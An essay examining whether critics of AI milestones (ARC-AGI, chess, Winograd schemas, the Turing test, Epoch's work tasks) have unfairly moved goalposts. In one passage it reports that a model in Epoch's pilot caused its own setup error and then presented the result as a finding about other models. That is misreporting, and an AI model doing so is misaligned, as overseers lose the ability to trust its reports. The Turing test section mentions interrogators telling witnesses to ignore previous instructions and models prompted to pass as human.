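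Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave it each grid as rows of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colors, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, but Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had helped or whether the developers had included the material on purpose.

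If familiarity with the format explained much of the models' success, their scores should have fallen on a new format. The scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 fit that explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because the games also required new abilities and the standard harness lowered the scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a harness that made the model write down each game's rules as a program and test them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 went from 13% to 95% without any change to the model itself. Some of that gain came from the good working method the harness's designers supplied, but the model clearly had more ability than its first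 scores suggested.

### Is the series progressive?

*Summits and Goalposts* argues that ARC Prize's successive tests are legitimate revisions because each version states in advance what would count as success, much as astronomers predicted Neptune's position before Galle found it. The comparison is a little generous. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score at launch is partly a result of the design. The astronomers could not control where Galle would find a planet.

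ARC Prize did make some riskier predictions. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even when they solved a game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, ARC Prize acknowledged that this was wrong for the best models. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

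The January report similarly predicted that better engineering would be enough for high accuracy on the older puzzles, but that solving them efficiently still required "fundamental science and new ideas". By December four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in a contest that strictly limits hardware and running time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes one system's 87% to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. That sounds more like engineering than a scientific breakthrough, though people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a new idea.

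The series has been theoretically progressive, but two of its predictions about efficiency were inaccurate. This is still a better record than that of critics who never make predictions. But both predictions underestimated AI, so anyone who doubted AI because of them now has less reason to.

### The objection that the series can never be lost

If ARC Prize releases a harder test every time AI passes the last one, it can indefinitely postpone the conclusion that AI is generally intelligent. After Astra's result, intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, argued that the model was "effectively AGI" because it had passed the best-known test of progress toward AGI after the designers had repeatedly made the test harder.

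ARC Prize replies that it never called the test sufficient, and that it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It now describes the games as too tightly bounded to represent the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but continually adding new indicators could still delay the conclusion that a system is AGI indefinitely.

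Chollet's better reply is a stopping rule he gave in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Under this rule, designers cannot simply make the tests harder, because ordinary people must still find them easy. Outsiders can also track how long each version lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if one accepts the provider adapter. If later versions fall even faster, the designers may be running out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

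One weakness of the rule is that nobody can show that creating such a task is impossible, only that a particular team tried and failed, and Chollet doesn't say how long they have to try. Another is that a single odd gap in AI's abilities could delay the verdict for years, even if AI did every job better than people. If skilled designers searched hard and found no such tasks, that would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but a few remaining tasks would be only weak evidence against it. Chollet and colleagues use the rule to judge both the presence and the absence of AGI, since their January report concludes that by this definition AGI had not yet arrived.

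ARC-AGI-4 may show whether ARC Prize will keep to Chollet's rule. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release the test in early 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Many people rarely have such ideas. If ordinary people cannot easily pass the test, an AI's failure on it would not count under the rule, and treating that failure as proof that AGI has not arrived would change the standard.

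### Patel's defense of shifting goalposts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". He once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough for AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. By late 2025 he thought AI had solved these problems, yet it was nowhere near automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is roughly what he means by AGI. He concluded that there is more to intelligence and labor than he had realized.

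This is a stronger argument than saying that a machine passed a test but obviously isn't intelligent, because Patel has evidence from outside the tests. Companies still employ people to do the work. Knowledge workers also earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks customers would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He wrote that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was "4 orders of magnitude off".

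Revenue is a useful standard because developers can't raise it just by training a model on test questions. But it measures ability only if customers adopt capable AI quickly and pay a price that reflects what it can do. Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse. He argues that companies put skilled immigrants to work almost immediately, and that a human-level AI would be even easier to hire. Chollet and colleagues expected existing AI to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses. They cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its "thinking" mode. Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI companies, which could also push prices so low that revenue stays far below the wages of the workers AI replaces.

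Future revenue could also count against Patel's view, because he expects AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, $300 billion would be 1% of their wages, narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to two.

Suppose that revenue reached $300 billion in 2027 instead. That would still be far too little to suggest that AI had replaced most knowledge workers, but it would suggest that AI was becoming useful faster than Patel thought. He thought that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate pessimists predicted. If revenue shows how capable AI is, as he says, he would then have to expect AGI sooner than he did in 2025, unless he had other evidence for a later date.

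Patel also predicts that he will revise again. He writes that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job as people do, which he currently considers the main thing missing. He expects to respond that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". This is consistent as long as he treats continual learning as one requirement among several, though it can look like a promise never to concede. He also discounts the milestone in advance, as someone who expects to be disappointed by it should.

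His explanation of what AI lacks is weaker than his standard for when it has arrived. Nobody can test a prediction about X, Y and Z until he says what they are, so that part of his revision is degenerating for now. His standard is that AI must be able to do nearly all knowledge work, and it can stay the same even if the list of missing abilities grows. Changing the standard after AI met it would be much harder to defend. He appears to have changed it once already, since he says that AI has in many ways surpassed what he would previously have called AGI.

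### Five checks

A critic can ask five questions about anyone who has downgraded a milestone:

- Did they hold the new standard before the machine passed?
- Is there independent evidence that the machine used a narrow solution?
- Would they have raised the same flaw if the machine had failed?
- Does the new standard run a real risk of being met?
- Did they concede anything?

If a standard was on record before the result, that is good evidence that nobody invented it to explain the result away. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether fixing criteria in advance keeps people from bending them. Chollet has defined intelligence by learning efficiency since 2019, which counts in his favor, but his stopping rule dates only from ARC Prize's announcement of o3's success. A late standard can still be legitimate, because people may learn something true about a test only after a machine passes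 it.

Skeptics may also have held a standard without noticing. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student who had close friendships with people they knew only through text. Thinking about AI companions made the student realize that these friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them traveled nearby. The student would have been hurt if a friend had come close and not gotten in touch. That expectation shows that the standard existed before anyone stated it, and a skeptic who claims an unstated standard should be able to point to something similar. Checking whether a standard predates the milestone can also be too lenient. Before Deep Blue won, Gelernter had declared that no feat could ever show that a computer had a mind, so his standard passes the check even though no computer could meet it.

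Independent evidence of a narrow solution can come from the machine itself or from a simpler program that does the same task. For ARC-AGI, Gemini's knowledge of the color code is evidence of the first kind. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is evidence of the second. It is a small network with 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Another network, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Neither network is a plausible candidate for general intelligence, so a good part of ARC-AGI-1 evidently does not require it.

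Evidence of a narrow solution rarely shows how much of a high score that solution explains. A program that solves 45% of the puzzles does not show how GPT-6.2 solved 98.5%. Outsiders may also miss a narrow solution because a company keeps its training data secret, so failing to find one does not prove that the machine used a broad solution.

The question about failure helps identify people who examine a test only when they dislike the result, and it applies equally to promoters. OpenAI looked into the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6's low score puzzled it, and it might not have looked as hard if the score had been high. When Astra came out, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News coverage, including TNW's, compared this figure with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the older model had used the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6's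 7.8%. People who warn about AI and find fault with a safety test only after a model passes it deserve the same suspicion.

Usually, a critic can only guess what someone would have said about a result that did not occur. Someone with a motive to find flaws can also find a real one. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, which discarded Astra's reasoning after every move. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, and Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its own. OpenAI's motive was a good reason to check its claim, and the evidence supported the claim. Chollet and colleagues' overfitting complaint is easier to defend because they published it while the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was still 24%.

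It is easier to judge whether the new standard could be met. ARC-AGI-3 clearly could, since a model mastered it within six months. A demand for trillions of dollars in revenue could also be met in principle, but it protects whoever makes it from being proved wrong for years. A skeptic can also protect a conclusion with a series of achievable standards, by replacing each one without ever becoming less skeptical. Some people sincerely hold standards that no behavior can meet, such as Searle's requirement of consciousness, but they should not offer chess or puzzles as tests.

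Concessions matter because a person who believed in a test can rarely stop trusting it entirely without changing some of their other views. Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating theory as long as its supporters admitted its poor record. ARC Prize made such a concession when it acknowledged that its prediction about action efficiency had failed. Patel made one when he wrote that the charge of goalpost shifting is "often fair".

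Words like these are easy to say, so a critic should look for changes in what the person predicts or claims. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines "capable of highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were firmly in the realm of science fiction. After Astra, ARC Prize accepted that the best models could adapt efficiently, at least within its games, and turned its attention to innovation. This specific concession leaves ARC Prize with a smaller claim to defend. However, a person who always called the puzzles a weak indicator may have almost nothing to retract.

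## Testing whether a machine passed by narrow means

The claim that a machine passed a milestone by narrow means is a factual claim about the machine or the test, so people can check it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. They can look at how the machine works, change the task to see whether the machine still succeeds, or examine whether the test measures what people thought it did.

### Inspecting the method

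Deep Blue is the easiest case because its engineers wrote the method and published it. To choose a move, the machine considered its legal moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, typically about 12 turns deep. It followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further. It then used an *evaluation function* to score the resulting positions, a formula that awards points for things like extra pieces, a safe king and well-placed pawns. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, counted roughly 8,000 such features in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine then worked backward from the scores, assuming that each player would always pick their best move.

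A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let Deep Blue skip most of the search. If it already had a decent move and found that one reply to a knight move would make it lose its queen, it could reject the knight move without examining the other replies. Grandmasters also helped prepare a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a database supplied perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces.

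None of these parts would help with anything except chess. The chips could score a chess position but had no way to represent a tax form or a sentence. McDermott's point that a grandmaster's brain would also look blind in enough detail does not answer this argument, which concerns where the method works, not how simple its steps are. Later programs showed more clearly that playing chess well required a good method for chess, not enormous computing power. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

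Hernández-Orallo suggests, however, that it was really the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. The team certainly had general intelligence, and it put a lot of chess knowledge into the evaluation function. But the inspection showed that a machine can *play* championship chess without general ability, which is the claim that matters for judging the machine.

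Skeptics could have known most of this beforehand. Shannon's 1950 paper already proposed combining search with an evaluation function, so its readers had reason to suspect that chess had a narrow solution. Skeptics should have trusted chess less as a test long before 1997.

Inspection is much harder with language models, because nobody wrote their methods. Training sets billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out afterward what those numbers do. They have managed this for some small tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own account of its method is therefore poor evidence. Nobody can yet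 trace how a model produces a long argument or a whole conversation. Hernández-Orallo noticed in 2016 that researchers were already moving from "white-box" evaluation, which examines the program, to "black-box" evaluation, which relies on behavior alone.

### Changing the task

If a model has memorized the answers to a test, small changes to the questions should make it fail. The Winograd schemas are a good case because their designers tried hard to rule out shortcuts.

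Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema test in 2011 and named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the 1970s. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. Replace "big" with "small", and "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote in 2012 that even access to a large body of English text might not help a machine much.

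That expectation was wrong. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar problems had passed 90%.

It was reasonable to suspect that answers had leaked, and some had, but the leak explained little of GPT-3's score on the 273 standard Winograd schemas. When OpenAI checked the model's training data in 2020, it found 132 of the schemas there, though in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored only 2.6 points lower on the schemas that the check had not flagged.

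Researchers found better evidence for a different shortcut. Some schemas can be solved by word association. If a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, a program can choose the roof just because people often repair roofs. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this in *Back to Square One* (2021) by deleting parts of the sentences so that nobody could properly work out the pronoun. Models still beat chance. When the researchers gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, popular models that had not trained on similar problems did no better than guessing.

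Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2020) changed the sentences in ways that barely affect their meaning, such as using synonyms or changing a character's gender. These changes affected models' answers more than people's. The comparison with people matters because a lower score on the altered questions could simply mean that they are harder.

The evidence therefore supported the skeptics about the models of 2019 to 2021, although not for the reason they usually gave. It does not automatically apply to later models. On WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 problems filtered to remove easy word associations, the best model scored 79% when the test came out, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, and the leading developers have since mostly stopped reporting scores on it. Current models also edit long documents and carry out instructions full of ambiguous pronouns, which they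 could hardly do if they regularly misread those pronouns.

Some evidence still points to weakness in more recent models. Ine Gevers and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande problems in *WinoWhat* and found that every model they tested did significantly worse on the paraphrased versions. They then looked for the problems in the models' training data and concluded that memorization had a minimal effect. But they tested open models well behind today's best, so a skeptic would need to run the paraphrased problems on a 2026 system before applying the finding to it.

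Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, published a review with Vid Kocijan and others called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They conceded that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had human-level common sense. The evidence about the early models is consistent with that denial, but Davis and Morgenstern had to give up the belief that a machine could hardly do well on such sentences without common sense.

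### Examining the test itself

A machine can also pass without any trick because the test was measuring something other than what it was meant to measure. Philosophers raised this worry about the Turing test decades before any machine passed it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He tried to prove this with Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up its answers in a giant table. He also objected, more practically, that the result of a Turing test depends on the judges, since gullible ones might accept a mindless program such as ELIZA and prejudiced ones might reject an intelligent machine.

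Daniel Dennett defended the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He thought that nothing could pass an unrestricted conversation with a determined judge unless it could also do countless other intelligent things. To show how much ordinary conversation requires, he used Winograd's pair of sentences about a group denied a permit because "they" feared or advocated violence. He wasn't worried about Blockhead, since nobody could build it. But he warned that his defense did not cover weaker versions of the test, in which judges chat politely or stick to a few topics.

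*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in Turing's original three-party format. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific.

The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal version told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The "persona" version also told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both versions included practical information, such as recent news. The experiment also included ELIZA to check that interrogators were not simply guessing.

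The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, using figures from the journal version of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

| Machine | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
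| LLaMa-3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine most of the time, so they were paying some attention. But they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four. The five-minute limit does not fully explain this, because in new games that ran for a full 15 minutes, interrogators still chose GPT-5 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

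The results give some support to Block's complaint about judges. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both sets of instructions, yet the persona doubled its score. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, but did no better. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the better clues that it was human.

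Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks can fully explain a pass, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. They are partly right, since ELIZA would not have reached 73% by using slang, so the persona needed a fluent model. But being more convincing than a stranger in a short chat may require much less than general intelligence.

Dennett's defense mostly holds too, because few of the interrogators did what he asked of a judge. Small talk came up in 61% of games, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but they rarely tried this. A defender of Dennett can fairly say that the study did not run his version of the test. They should also say now what would count as running it, perhaps an hour with expert judges who earn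 money for being right. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, experts and incentives for future studies.

After the pass, Bergen said that passing the Turing test "forces us to rethink what it measures", according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He and Jones say it measures "humanlikeness". They had expressed similar doubts before the pass. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a simpler version with a single witness, in which GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games and real people in 66%. They noted that interrogators relied mainly on style and social cues, and concluded that intelligence in a narrow sense was not sufficient to pass.

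That conclusion mostly makes failure less informative, since an intelligent machine might fail for writing in the wrong style. It doesn't show that an unintelligent machine could pass. To argue that, a skeptic needs evidence like the 2025 comparison between the two sets of instructions, and even that comparison shows only that style matters a great deal, not that GPT-4.5 lacked intelligence.

### Demanding more of machines than of people

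The Turing test is also unfair to machines in one respect, because the machine has to imitate a person while the person only has to be honest. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this kind of mistake *anthropocentric bias* and describe two forms of it. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something unrelated to that ability caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful method merely because people don't use it.

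A dispute about grammar illustrates the mistake about failures. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received training on the task, while the models got no examples. After he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did better than the people. In a more recent case, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose when models could keep their reasoning between moves.

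The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a similar argument about machine vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *Competence* is what a system knows or can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does under particular conditions. Psychologists routinely make this distinction for people, since a tired student can fail an exam on material they understand. Firestone wanted them to make it for machines too, and to compare humans and machines under the same constraints.

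In one of his examples, a vision program confidently labels images that look like meaningless static to people as, say, an armadillo. The program has to choose a label from a fixed list that doesn't include "static", so its choice doesn't prove that it sees nothing the way people do. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose between labels in the same way, the participants picked the program's label much more often than chance would predict.

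People are especially at risk of bias about methods when they inspect a machine. Claude adds in an odd way, but its method is not a poor one, and it would not understand addition any better if it carried the one. Deep Blue could fairly be called narrow because its method worked only for chess. If a strange method works on a wide range of new problems, its strangeness is not evidence that the solution is narrow.

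A promoter could also abuse these arguments by claiming after every failure that the model had the competence but the conditions were wrong. That claim needs the same kind of test as a claim about narrow solutions. Lampinen ran such a test by identifying the obstacle, removing it, and showing that the score went up. Without a result like that, the failure should still count as some evidence that the ability is missing.

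### Tests against a human work standard

The research group Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these problems by giving models work that its own staff do and holding them to the same standard. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's employee standard on any of the tasks. Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set the index's record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

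Epoch's graders score each piece of work against a *rubric*, a list of requirements the work must meet. Only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

An earlier round of the study, which used 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, shows more clearly what goes wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index at the time, according to an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), but its higher rank did not bring a better score on these tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented this as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. In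 general, models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at work that required judgment.

Anyone who claimed that a model with top benchmark scores could replace a researcher should withdraw the claim, at least for researchers at Epoch. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and research ability. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and their designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on human ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly found that models often ranked differently on ARC-AGI than they did by user preference. They propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs across tasks.

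But Epoch's result does not show that the models passed their earlier tests by narrow means. A model, like some people, can be very good at mathematics and bad at noticing a flaw in its own experiment. Missing the employee standard also does not prove that a model lacks general intelligence, because human contractors can miss it too. Epoch compared some of the work with the lower standard it would expect of a contractor, and two Claude models met that standard when analyzing a data center.

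The score of zero also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that step. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful, and they were open about it. But if Epoch drops every task that a model masters, models will always fail the rest. A critic who quotes the zero should mention that the chart task was removed.

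A pass-or-fail standard can also hide progress. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects such as architecture and video editing, and counts a project as automated if human judges consider the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%. Fable 5 still failed most projects, but its result gave anyone who had taken the 2.5% as evidence that models only do well on artificial tests less reason to think so.

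Epoch could learn more about why the models fail by giving them the rubric in advance. If a model's score jumped, the model probably had the skills but lacked information about what Epoch wanted. If the score barely moved, that lack of information would be a poor explanation for the failure.

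## What skeptics said before and after

Tests of machines can show whether a milestone had a narrow solution, but showing that a person moved a goalpost also requires comparing what they said before and after a machine passed the milestone. Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus all published specific claims about what computers could not do, and later had to respond when computers improved.

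### Hofstadter on chess and music

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter ended a chapter with ten questions about AI and his speculative answers. He answered no to the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He wrote that programs might come to beat anyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He believed that real intelligence requires the ability to "jump out of the system", and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

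Hofstadter came close here to saying that any program that could play championship chess would have general intelligence, though he warned that his opinions might change. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts choose moves by recognizing familiar kinds of position, and that programs would never match them without a general ability to recognize abstract concepts. In the mid-1970s the best programs still played like good amateurs.

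By February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess. In a New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, he said a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". In 1979 he had ranked chess with musical composition and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now ranked it below them because he thought music and writing required a soul.

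He does well on most of the five checks. Deep Blue's published design was independent evidence that the solution was narrow. He also conceded his mistake plainly. In 2007 he said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion, and in 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong". The weak point is that he probably would not have found the same flaw in chess if computers had kept losing, since Hearst's argument would have explained the losses. That does not make the revision illegitimate, but he learned about the flaw from the result and should have trusted his next test less.

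Hofstadter's next test was music, the subject of another of his 1979 speculations, so he did not invent it to escape from Deep Blue. He later said that he would have staked his life on that speculation. The test was also one that a program might pass. A program called EMI composed pieces in the style of Chopin, and at the Eastman School of Music Hofstadter asked an audience that included music faculty to tell one of them from a little-known Chopin mazurka. Many of the faculty picked the wrong one. Hofstadter said that EMI terrified him, though he could have objected that imitating a style is mechanical or that two short pieces make a poor test.

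One admirer, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, defended the chess prediction more stubbornly than Hofstadter did. Davis, who later helped design the Winograd test, reread the book after Kasparov won the 1996 match. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that Deep Blue had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction, but that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame this human advantage, as Deep Blue did a year later. But Kasparov's victory could not support the point if a machine's victory would not have counted against it.

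### Hofstadter on language models

According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines cross the borders of "real intelligence", people redraw them to keep humanity distinct. His own treatment of language models at first looked like another example of this AI effect.

Hofstadter's 2022 essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, describes absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender asked OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and the model answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to this because his forecasting record was unimpressive. A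 reader later tried some of the questions on GPT-4 and found that it got them right.

In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Douglas Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He thought AI systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that they might very soon be far more intelligent. Part of him expected this in five years and part of him in twenty. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes the interview.

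He said which of his beliefs had been wrong, so this was more than a change of tone. He had once written that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from an architecture far simpler than a brain's. Now he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He may have been too surprised by this, because a language model feeds each word it writes back into itself, so the process as a whole does loop. He also said that the human mind was perhaps less mysterious than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

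Hofstadter still criticized some of what the models wrote. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty". The two statements are compatible, because a system can write badly and still be improving at a frightening rate.

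### Dreyfus and the chess program

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus in the 1960s to evaluate its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND published his pessimistic report over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the researchers he had criticized.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared Simon's predictions with the results up to then. Besides his chess forecast, Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus found that the field had stalled. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's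 deadline.

In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost to a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The AI researcher Seymour Papert arranged the game, and his *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) described Dreyfus as "very roundly trounced". Simon, who watched, remembered a closer game, and *MacHack Attack*, a history of the program, quotes him as calling it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". The program played at an amateur level, with a provisional tournament rating of 1239.

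SIGART, a computer science newsletter, printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus replied that this misquoted him, because he had stated a fact and made no prediction. This account comes from Papert, who was hostile to Dreyfus and also wrote that his facts were "almost always wrong". But the sentence supports Dreyfus, because it is in the present tense and describes the programs of 1965.

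The trouble is that the report also made predictions. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas:

- simple association, such as memorizing nonsense syllables
- everyday activity without fixed rules, such as using language
- simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe
- complex formal problems, such as chess and Go

He thought digital computers could handle simple association and simple formal problems, but not everyday activity. He considered complex formal problems "amenable to only a small extent". He wrote in his summary that significant progress on everyday activity or complex formal problems "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

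Dreyfus argued that a chess program, unlike a person, needs exact definitions. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a player has to consider who is ahead, who is attacking and what else might happen on the board. But some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A person leaves the idea loose and makes it as precise as each move requires. Dreyfus thought a program would either use a crude definition and play crudely, or refine the definition until it became circular. He allowed that a machine could in principle calculate every possible game, but no real machine could finish.

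After Dreyfus lost to Greenblatt's chess program, Papert rightly asked whether the program was a "significant" development. If Dreyfus said no, because the program was only a decent tournament player, he was merely denying that computers could play better than most people, and he had no grounds for accusing optimists of something close to self-delusion. If he said yes, he had been wrong about chess, and readers needed a reason to trust the same method on language or vision. Dreyfus's reply, as Papert reports it, addresses neither point. Dreyfus had used bad chess programs as evidence that computers were near their limit, so a better program should have made him place that limit further away.

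Dreyfus does better than most skeptics on two other checks, because he set a standard in advance and it could be met. Another researcher, Paul Armer, had asked for "milestones", tasks that only humans could do at the time but that machines might eventually manage. In a footnote, Dreyfus offered the tasks in his second area, which included translating a natural language and recognizing varied and distorted patterns, and contended that no digital computer would succeed at them. Computers now do both, so the claim as he worded it was wrong.

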